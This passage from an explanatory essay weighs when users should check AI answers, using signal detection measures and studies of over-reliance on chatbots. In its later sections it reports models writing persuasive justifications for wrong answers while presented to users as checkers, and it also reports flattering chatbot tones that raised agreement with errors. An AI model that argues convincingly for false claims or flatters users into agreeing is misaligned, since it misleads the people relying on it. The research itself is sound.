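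| User | Wrong claims checked | Right claims checked | Checking discrimination | d′ | Net saving, 20 of 100 wrong | Net saving, 20 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks half of everything | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0 points | 0 | 30,000 | −60,000 |
| Checks selectively | 15 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 62.5 points | 1.8 | 55,000 | 32,500 |
| Checks everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0 points | undefined | 60,000 | −120,000 |

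The user who checks everything checks every wrong claim but has no discrimination, because they check right claims just as often. This user still saves the most when 20% of claims are wrong, because at that rate even checking a random claim is well worth the 200 it takes. When 2% of claims are wrong, only the selective user's checking is worthwhile.

The d′ column (pronounced "d prime", and unrelated to the d in the checking rule) comes from signal detection theory, which researchers first used to study how well people pick out a radar signal from noise. Imagine that every claim raises some amount of doubt in the user, who checks it if the doubt exceeds a personal threshold. Wrong claims raise more doubt on average, but some right claims look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average doubt that wrong claims raise and the average that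 right claims raise, in standard deviations. Bias describes where the user sets the threshold. If W is the share of wrong claims that the user checks and R is the share of right claims, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

bias = −½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(12.5%) is −1.15. The selective user therefore has a d′ of 0.67 + 1.15, or about 1.8. Their bias is 0.24, which means they lean slightly against checking, while a negative bias would mean they lean towards it.

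When a user checks every claim, d′ is undefined because z(100%) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of checks and 1 to the number of claims, for wrong and right claims separately. Here that gives a d′ of −0.5, as if the user preferred to check right claims, but the value is negative only because there are fewer wrong claims than right ones. For such users, the percentage-point difference between the checking rates for wrong and right claims is a safer measure.

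The same formulas work for final verdicts if W and R are the shares of wrong and right claims that a user rejects. But verdict sensitivity does not measure checking discrimination. Someone who opens every source and reads it carefully has no checking discrimination but may have excellent verdict sensitivity.

Separating sensitivity from bias can change how an experiment's results are interpreted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations may have made people slightly more willing to follow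 any advice, which improves the overall score if most of the advice is right.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's performance with that of a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It measures how much of the shortfall comes from relying on the AI too much or too little, and how much comes from failing to tell cases apart.

The manager's figures allow a similar split. With 20 wrong claims in 100, a perfect checker would open the sources for only those 20 and save 76,000. Someone with the selective user's sensitivity and the best possible threshold would save about 65,400, while the selective user saves 55,000. Imperfect sensitivity accounts for about 10,600 of this user's shortfall, and checking too little accounts for the other 10,400. Encouraging the user to check more could recover the 10,400, but recovering the 10,600 would take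 better clues about which claims are wrong.

### How experiments can mislead

Errors are hard to study at realistic rates. If 2% of endorsements are wrong, a participant has to go through about 1,000 claims to see 20 wrong ones. Researchers therefore plant errors, and some make 30%, 50% or 100% of the answers wrong. When every answer is wrong, a participant who distrusts everything scores as well as one who can tell which answers need checking.

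A high error rate also changes how much checking makes sense. The next table shows what an ideal user would do given the selective user's sensitivity (a d′ of 1.8) and the manager's costs.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Wrong claims the user should check | Right claims the user should check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 76% |
| 20% | 96% | 48% |
| 2% | 65% | 8% |

This user is equally able in all three rows. They would check almost every wrong claim in an experiment with a 50% error rate, but at a 2% error rate they should let about a third of the wrong claims through. Checking discrimination measured in percentage points also varies, from under 25 to over 55, so d′ is better for comparing experiments with different error rates.

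Real people tend to miss rare errors. In visual search studies, people looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare. Some of this effect may be a sensible response to the odds, as in the table, and some may come from declining attention. Bahner and colleagues cite several studies of automation in which highly and consistently reliable systems led to complacency.

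The Berlin students showed no such effect. Among those who had not encountered an earlier failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. The groups were small and the longest sessions lasted only two hours, so this is weak evidence about someone who has used a reliable model for a year.

Planted errors may also change how participants check. One wrong diagnosis made the Berlin students check more for the rest of the session. At an error rate of 30%, a participant has an 83% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer in the first five, compared with about 10% at an error rate of 2%. If participants notice the early errors, most of the experiment measures how people check when they already know that the model makes mistakes.

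Instructions can have a similar effect. Asking participants to judge whether an AI model's answer is right gives them a reason to doubt it, which the manager didn't have. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. When participants only evaluate answers, they have no competing tasks. The Berlin researchers gave students other tasks, but they also told them to check, so their results probably understate how often people skip checks when nobody mentions checking.

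Low stakes are another problem. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, mostly crowd workers, and about seven used a simulated AI system. A crowd worker who accepts a wrong answer may lose a small bonus or nothing, while every check takes time they could spend on another paid task. Under the checking rule, accepting everything may be their best choice. Researchers would record this as over-reliance, but it would be weak evidence of how the same person would treat a supplier's audit report at work.

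Some researchers drop participants who never open the source, as in an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. This removes people who may not have been paying attention, but it also removes people who chose to accept the claim without checking, which is one of the two choices under study. Suppose 100 people use a tool that links to its sources. Sixty never open a link and catch 10% of the errors, and the other 40 catch 70%. Dropping the 60 raises the average share of errors caught from 34% to 70%. Researchers can instead screen for attention with a question unrelated to the source and keep everyone who passes, including those who opened nothing.

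## How often do people check, and do they check the right claims?

People seldom open the links in an AI model's answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates ask nine chatbots questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, then study the answers and judge their accuracy. The researchers gave no instructions about the references and recorded the students' mouse activity. ChatGPT's references had the highest hover and click rates of the nine, at about 22% and 12%.

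The 12% figure could be a share of references or a share of answers, and the two imply different amounts of checking. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so a student who opened 12% of them would have opened about one per answer, which may be enough for a simple question. If students instead clicked on something in 12% of answers, they judged about seven answers in eight without opening a source. Ouyang and Narechania say that participants often agreed with an answer without viewing its references. They call the study preliminary, and 12 students are too few to rank the platforms. These students had explicit instructions to judge accuracy, so people without such instructions probably check less.

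Records of everyday searching point the same way. TheWrap's *Google’s AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half* reports on research by Pew, which logged 68,879 Google searches by 900 people. An AI summary appeared in 18% of the searches, and users clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of those occasions. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. (Google may show summaries more often for simple questions, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference.)

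In surveys, people say they check much more often. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) draws on a survey in six countries. Of respondents who had seen AI-written search answers, 33% said they always or often clicked the links, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did. In the institute's 2026 survey, according to Press Gazette, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The Decoder gives a figure of 4% from the same survey, but that is a share of all respondents, including those who never use chatbots for news. The two figures agree if about one respondent in ten uses chatbots for news. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British study in which one in four ChatGPT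 users said they click through.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the click records. Suppose a third of users say they click always or often, and they make all the clicks. At an overall rate of 1%, they would be clicking in about one search out of 33, which few people would call "often". The surveys and the Pew research cover different populations, and heavy searchers count for more in the Pew figures, but a gap this large still suggests that many people overestimate how often they click.

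A click rate of 1% may be high enough, since many searches have little at stake. Users would be checking well if their few clicks fell mostly on wrong answers that mattered, but neither the click records nor the surveys show which answers were wrong.

### An experiment that recorded where people looked

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, randomly assigned to the questions. Participants could click a button to search Google, ask the chatbot more questions, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

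For each question, a little over half of the participants opened at least one page that was not an AI tool or AI summary. People click through far less often in everyday searching, and the study's set-up probably explains much of the difference. Participants earned a small reward, could see a search button and knew that the extension was recording them. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, which removed some of the people least likely to check.

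Participants rarely opened the chatbot's own sources. Its links accounted for roughly 20 of the 2,000 visits to non-AI pages, or 1%. Participants ran new searches instead, which is verification in the broad sense but not checking as defined earlier. A new search may be better for a trivia question, since it can reveal that the chatbot's source is wrong. The manager could not do the same, because the supplier's audit report is the only public record of what the auditors tested.

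Eighty-two participants opened non-AI pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. Their own accounts suggest they were more selective. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, and only 33 said they always checked. Some of the 115 may have been selective in their use of AI tools, but many seem to have followed a fixed habit while feeling that they were judging each case.

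People were not measurably more or less likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong. In a statistical model of who opened a non-AI page, the coefficient for a right answer was 0.02 (p = .92), where zero means no difference. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open a page, with odds about 15 times lower for each standard deviation of trust. Participants were more likely to open one if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot, with odds about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation of perceived difficulty.

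Yazan and colleagues conclude that the decision to verify depends mainly on the user and very little on the answer. But checking may have partly influenced the trust and difficulty ratings. Participants rated the difficulty of each question after answering it, and rated their trust in chatbots at the end of the experiment. Someone who had searched and found information that contradicted the chatbot would have had good reason to rate the question as harder and chatbots as less trustworthy.

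### How much the null result shows

The coefficient of 0.02 does not prove that people cannot tell which answers to check, because most participants opened a page either for every answer or for none. Someone who looked up all six answers may still have suspected the three wrong ones more. In signal detection terms, these 145 people showed a strong bias, but their sensitivity is unknown. Almost all the evidence about sensitivity comes from the other 54 people, who answered 324 questions in total.

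For these 324 answers, the 95% interval around the coefficient runs from about −0.47 to 0.51. For a participant with a 50% chance of looking, this allows a difference of up to about 12 percentage points between right and wrong answers, in either direction. The selective user in the previous section, who checks 75% of wrong claims and 12.5% of right ones, would have a coefficient of about −3. On these questions, the 54 participants were on average far less selective than that, but they may have had a modest ability to pick out wrong answers.

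Participants also had very few clues that an answer was wrong. Yazan and colleagues wanted questions that chatbots get wrong, and found them where sources conflict. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many web pages wrongly put the elephants first. The chatbot's wrong answer to each question was the most common misleading answer in the search results. The researchers edited the right and wrong answers to give them a similar structure, and kept only answers whose links worked. This was sensible experimental practice, but it removed signs of error that a user might notice elsewhere, such as a dead link.

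The experiment assigned the chatbot's errors at random, so participants could not predict them from a question's difficulty or subject. In ordinary use, chatbots presumably make more mistakes on harder questions. Someone who looks things up only when a question seems hard may therefore check the right claims fairly often in ordinary use, even though they would have checked wrong answers no more often than correct ones in this experiment.

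With so few clues, checking every answer or none can be the right policy. If all six answers seem equally likely to be wrong, and the reward and effort are the same for each, then p × d × L > c holds for every question or for none. A participant who searches quickly should look up all six, and one who values the time more than the reward should look up none. The split between the 82 and the 63 is what we would expect from reasonable people who had no way to tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

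The result is only suggestive. People did not pick out the plausible errors, but the researchers had removed most of the clues from them. The sample may also be unusual, since most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

### Familiarity, tone and second opinions

Familiarity with a topic did not measurably change whether participants opened non-AI pages, but it made them more likely to accept the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. One likely reason is that the wrong answers were common misconceptions. A participant who had once read about elephants and mirrors would have recognised the chatbot's wrong answer and mistaken that recognition for knowledge. But participants knew little about the topics on average (their mean rating was about 2 out of 7), so the result is weak evidence about experts.

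Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the others had one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warm tone did not measurably affect whether people looked elsewhere, but it made them more likely to agree with wrong answers (a coefficient of 0.72, p = .030). The effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large (0.66, p = .057), though it just missed the usual significance threshold. The researchers stress the result for wrong answers as a hidden cause of over-reliance, but the simplest explanation for both results is that a friendly tone makes people slightly readier to agree with anything.

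Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, but those who visited more AI sources, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summaries, were. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest that consulting another AI tool can be a good way to verify an answer.

The data only weakly support that advice. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate than people who used fewer, but a given person did no better on the questions where they used more of them. The advantage may come from the kind of person who consults several AI tools, rather than from consulting them. Visiting AI sources was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot was right, but with no clear difference when it was wrong, so the second tool seems mainly to have reassured people about answers that were already correct.

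Ordinary websites may have done badly because of how the researchers chose the questions. A search is unlikely to expose an error (d is low in the checking rule) when the results often repeat the wrong answer. The number of pages people view is also a poor measure of search quality, since people who find contradictions tend to keep looking.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

A user who isn't going to check can still decline to decide. The manager could postpone the approval. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments, with 3,132 people, that tested how access to an AI model affects this choice. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.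 Some had access to an AI model, whose answers to these questions were nearly always wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. In the next three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI answer appeared next to the question whether or not the participant wanted it.

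| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, AI answer always shown, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, AI answer always shown, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

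Without incentives, participants who had the model got 9.2% of their answers right across the three experiments, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't have it. Some of them must therefore have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right. Participants with the model were also much more confident. In the second experiment, their average confidence without incentives was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

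Incentives helped a little. With incentives, people who had the model asked it for advice less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3, in the third experiment) and got more answers right. They also declined more often in the third and fourth experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments showed this. The incentives were small and left most of the gap in place. Under the payment rule, a participant in the third experiment lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

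Some of the extra right answers came from people who rejected the AI's answer after seeing it. In the fourth experiment, everyone was shown the AI's advice, and incentives still doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. But the researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up, so we don't know if those who rejected the advice had checked the answer or trusted their own memory.

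Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the AI would fail, to rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool as an explanation for their results. This doesn't fully rule it out, because participants did not know that the advice was wrong. Whether it was reasonable to follow the advice depends on what they could have expected, and someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right would have had a fair reason to answer. The researchers also tried three current models, including GPT-5.5, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

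The experiments show that people rarely noticed the errors and were much less likely to decline to answer when an answer was available. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right. Because the AI was almost never right, the experiments cannot show whether people would have declined to answer more often after wrong advice than after right advice.

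### Following wrong answers to puzzles

Experiments that mix right and wrong advice can measure that difference. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents. The tempting answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

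Checking such an answer takes a few seconds of arithmetic and no outside source. But participants in the first experiment who consulted the assistant followed 79.8% of its wrong answers, compared with 92.7% of its right ones. The table shows the share of answers that people overrode in each experiment, and the last column shows the sensitivity calculated from their verdicts.

| Condition | Overrode wrong advice | Overrode right advice | Difference | d′ |
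|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 12.9 points | 0.6 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 5.7 points | 0.2 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −4.9 points | −0.1 |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 7.6 points | 0.3 |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 34.5 points | 1.2 |

People did discriminate, but only slightly in most conditions. Under a 30-second limit, they may not have discriminated at all. However, the change from the untimed condition could be due to chance, and some of the responses counted as overrides may be cases where people ran out of time to answer.

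Shaw and Nave call the adoption of AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Across the three experiments, they classify as surrender 73.2% of the cases in which a participant consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer. Participants overrode the assistant and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of these cases, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong in the other 7.1%.

The 73.2% figure probably exaggerates how often the assistant misled people. Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the final answer alone, and the assistant's wrong answers were mistakes that people also make unaided. In the first experiment, participants without an assistant got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on the wrong answer and then got the same answer from the assistant would count as having surrendered.

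Comparing accuracy avoids this problem. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could consult the assistant solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. But they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. If the assistant had no effect when people didn't open it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did. That is a serious effect, but much smaller than you would expect from a following rate of 80%.

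Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant were more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked participants how confident they were on each puzzle, and they were about as confident when the assistant had been wrong as when it had been right.

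The third experiment also produced the clearest improvement in participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They overrode wrong advice about twice as often as the other participants, and overrode right advice slightly less often. They probably worked through the puzzles themselves, since simply distrusting the assistant would have led them to reject more of its right answers too. On one puzzle that everyone had to do without the assistant, the group with bonuses and feedback was right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the other group. Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with the feedback, so we can't tell from their results which of the two mattered.

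Financial incentives seem to have helped less with the film questions, perhaps partly because the tasks differ. A motivated person can verify the price of the ball by adding two numbers, but they have to look up the colour of a uniform in a film they haven't seen. The manager is closer to the film participants, because thinking harder about the sentence won't reveal what is in the appendix.

### Which cues track error

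Yazan and colleagues asked participants what had made them trust or doubt the chatbot. Most cited intuition, such as a sense that an answer sounded wrong, as a reason for looking something up. When choosing a final answer, they relied most on whether several sources agreed. The next table shows how these and other features related to accuracy. A useful cue should improve accuracy when the chatbot is wrong without reducing it when the chatbot is right.

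| Feature | Accuracy when the chatbot was right | Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | Higher | Lower |
| More familiar with the topic | Higher | Lower |
| Question seemed harder for the chatbot | Lower | Higher |
| More confident in own answer | No clear effect | Higher |
| Knew more AI terms, such as "hallucination" | No clear effect | Higher |
| Opened more AI sources | Higher | No clear effect |
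| Opened more other websites | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The first three features changed how readily people accepted any answer. People with high trust did better on right answers and worse on wrong ones, while thinking a question was hard had the opposite effect. Overall, perceived difficulty slightly lowered accuracy because it led people to reject too many right answers. Errors occurred at random in this experiment, so perceived difficulty could hardly have improved accuracy.

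Confidence and knowledge of AI terms look more promising, but any benefit is small, because neither clearly improved accuracy when the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together. Participants rated their confidence after they had finished looking, so it is of limited use for deciding what to check. Knowledge of AI terms did not make people more likely to look elsewhere, so Yazan and colleagues suggest that it helps people evaluate what they find.

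Agreement between sources is good evidence only if the sources do not share a mistake. Many web pages repeat the story about elephants and mirrors, and a reader who found three of them would feel well informed. Judging an answer by whether it sounds right has a similar weakness. Readers can catch clumsy errors this way, but most people find the wrong answers to the puzzles and trivia questions plausible, and a language model's mistakes are often plausible too.

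Stakes are a different sort of cue. In the Reuters Institute survey, many people said they verify AI answers about health and politics through traditional sources. This makes sense under the checking rule even if claims on these subjects are wrong no more often than others. But the manager can't use stakes to choose which sentence to check within a single audit report if any of a dozen sentences would do about as much harm if false.

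Of the characteristics Shaw and Nave measured, trust in AI most consistently predicted following the assistant's wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment and in the pooled data. People who enjoy effortful thinking also followed fewer in the pooled data. These characteristics describe the user, so they can help predict who will miss an error but not which claim contains it.

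## What changes when a model acts as the verifier?

The participants in the film and puzzle experiments had to decide whether to believe an AI model's answer. The manager in the supplier example instead asks the model to verify a claim from someone else's report. A model can process a 140-page report in seconds and explain its verdict in a paragraph, and the manager may weigh that paragraph instead of opening the report. This can feel like checking, even though the manager hasn't compared the claim with the appendix.

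### A model's explanation in place of the source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, measured what people gain and lose by this. They recruited 162 people online to vet facts that an AI tool had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The tool had filled in five fields for each article, such as where the study took place and what it found. Its answers were all correct, so the researchers generated plausible wrong ones and used them for 30% of the answers participants saw. For example, one article reported that feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a large grouse, cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. In the wrong version, feeding them raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%.

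Each participant judged 15 answers and could click a button to open one kind of support. A third of participants could open the full article as a PDF. Another third could open the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the rest could open a model's explanation of whether the answer was right. The last two groups had no access to the full article.

The first six rows of the table give the published averages. The last three are calculations from them.

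| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI tool's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the support (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
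| Right answers accepted (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| d′ of the verdicts (derived) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

People who had the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right, while people with passages accepted slightly too few. Those with the explanation needed a little over half as long as people with the full article, and the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance (p = .08).

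The error detection rates follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures. With 70% of the answers right,

accuracy = 0.7 × (right answers accepted) + 0.3 × (wrong answers caught)

acceptance rate = 0.7 × (right answers accepted) + 0.3 × (1 − wrong answers caught)

Accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.6 × (share of wrong answers caught) − 0.3. In the explanation group this difference was −5.7 percentage points, so the group caught about 40% of the wrong answers. In the researchers' own tests on wrong answers, the explanation group also did worse than the full-article group, by 1.18 standard deviations, and worse than the passage group, by 1.78.

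Sensitivity is similar in all three groups, so the explanation seems mainly to have shifted people towards accepting. The explanation group missed more errors but rejected almost no right answers. Estimates of d′ from group averages are rough, especially when a rate is close to 100%. If the explanation group had accepted 97% of the right answers instead of 98%, its d′ would be 1.6, and at 99% it would be 2.1.

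People with the explanation may not have used their own judgement as well as the others did, even though their sensitivity was similar. They had little to go on besides the explanation, which was sometimes an argument that the answer was wrong. If this was the case for about 40% of the wrong answers, people who agreed with every explanation would have produced nearly the same figures.

Whether a shift towards accepting does harm depends on how common errors are. Suppose a missed error costs 5,000 and a wrongly rejected answer costs 2,000, as in the manager's earlier figures. If 30 in 100 answers are wrong, mistakes would cost about 92,000 with the explanation and 52,000 with the full article. If only two in 100 are wrong, and people still accept the same shares of right and wrong answers, mistakes would cost about 9,700 with the explanation and 20,600 with the full article. Accepting every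 answer unread would then cost 10,000, only slightly more than with the explanation.

### An advocate that people took for a checker

The explanation in this experiment was less of a check than participants believed. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI will check the answer", but prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate". It was also the same model that had extracted the right answers. A model with a neutral prompt would presumably have exposed more of the errors. The result is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a persuasive explanation than of how well AI models verify claims. This could easily happen in ordinary use too, because a user who asks a model why a claim is right is also asking it to argue for the claim.

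Participants who read the explanation had more trust in the tool whose answers it defended, but they trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. Across all participants, those who trusted the tool more also accepted more of its answers (r = .57). The researchers measured trust at the end, so people may have trusted the tool because they had accepted so many of its answers. Confidence hardly differed between the groups, which suggests that the people who missed the most errors did not notice that they were doing worse.

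The groups differed mainly on answers that listed or summarised several points, such as the threats to the animal. Accuracy did not measurably differ for single facts, such as the study's location. On the more complex answers, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. They also seemed more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People with passages tended to reject complex answers, possibly because three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm them. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, but it matters for the manager, whose claim rests on the results for all 212 controls.

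The experiment also doesn't show whether people would choose to check, because the researchers replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open the support. Two of the three groups could not open the source article, so we don't know how many would have opened it after a weak explanation.

### Explanations for one side and for both

An earlier experiment separated cases where the model's verdict was right from cases where it was wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers judge claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some workers saw only the claim. Others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or both. A fifth group saw two explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it. GPT-3.5 worked from the same ten paragraphs, and the verdicts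 in its single explanations were right 78% of the time.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the model's verdict was right | Accuracy when the model's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read the model's explanation were right 74% of the time overall, compared with 73% for people who read passages, and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, whereas the Berlin students who caught a wrong diagnosis had slowed down.

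Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but they then did worse when the model's ordinary verdict would have been right. The model could produce a convincing argument for a false claim. For example, it supported the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins by repeating the ranking as fact, although he was fifth. In about 42% of the reasons they gave, people described choosing the more convincing side, but a fluent model can make either side convincing. In another 27%, both explanations had reached the same verdict. This was a more useful clue because it suggested that the model could find no case for the opposite verdict.

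Showing people the source alongside the explanation did not solve the problem. People who had both took the longest, at 2.7 minutes per claim, and were right 43% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. With 16 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the combination was better than the passages alone. *Show me the evidence* (2026), however, concludes that evidence combined with an explanation offers valuable support for decisions.

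The passages were not an independent check on the model either. In 18.5% of cases, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed to judge the claim. The model's accuracy was 68% in those cases and 80% in the others, and people's accuracy fell too. A user who reads only the passages the model used will tend to miss the same evidence.

GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, and newer models would get more of these claims right, but that would not necessarily help people catch the remaining errors. When people who had only the explanation overruled a wrong one, their most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself, which better models presumably do less often.

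### A month of verifying news with a chatbot

Someone who leaves verification to a model for long enough may also get worse at it. In the checking rule, d would fall, because the person's own checks would find fewer errors. Rani, Danry and colleagues at MIT's Media Lab looked for this effect in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which followed 67 people from the US and the UK over four weeks. In each of three online sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fabricated. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without help.

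The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because they missed more of the fabricated ones.

Both tests came straight after a conversation with the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the result as a decline from before the study started. People's scores at the start of each session, before any help, are a better measure of lasting skill. Those scores fell by 6.8 points over the month, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no lasting decline.

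The sharper fall after using the chatbot could come from short-lived dependence on it or from tiredness. No group did the same task without AI, so we can't tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The researchers also spread 49 news items over the three sessions, and harder fakes in the last one could have contributed.

The experiment also cannot show over-reliance, because the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged. Participants who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and they were right to do so. A safer conclusion is that watching a chatbot verify news for a month did not measurably improve people's ability to verify it alone, although about a quarter of them felt that they were getting better.

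### Two models can miss the same error

The manager could also ask a second model to check the first one's verdict. In the trivia experiment, people who consulted other AI sources were somewhat more accurate, though mainly when the chatbot was already right. A second endorsement is weaker evidence if the two models tend to miss the same errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the relationship. If one model accepts a share m₁ of wrong claims, the other accepts a share m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

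share of wrong claims that both accept = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

The lenient model from the earlier example passes 95% of right claims and 30% of wrong ones. If 30% of claims are wrong, about 12% of its endorsements are wrong. If a second model has the same pass rates and its errors are independent of the first model's, both pass only 9% of the wrong claims, and about 4% of their joint endorsements are wrong. This is below the manager's 5% threshold, so the manager doesn't need to open the report. With a correlation of 0.25, which is about what Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written verdicts, both pass 14% of the wrong claims. About 6% of the joint endorsements are then wrong, and the manager should still check.

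Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false. Half of all the claims tested were false by design, because they came in pairs of opposites, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If only 10% had been false, about 6% of the accepted claims would have been false at the same acceptance rates.

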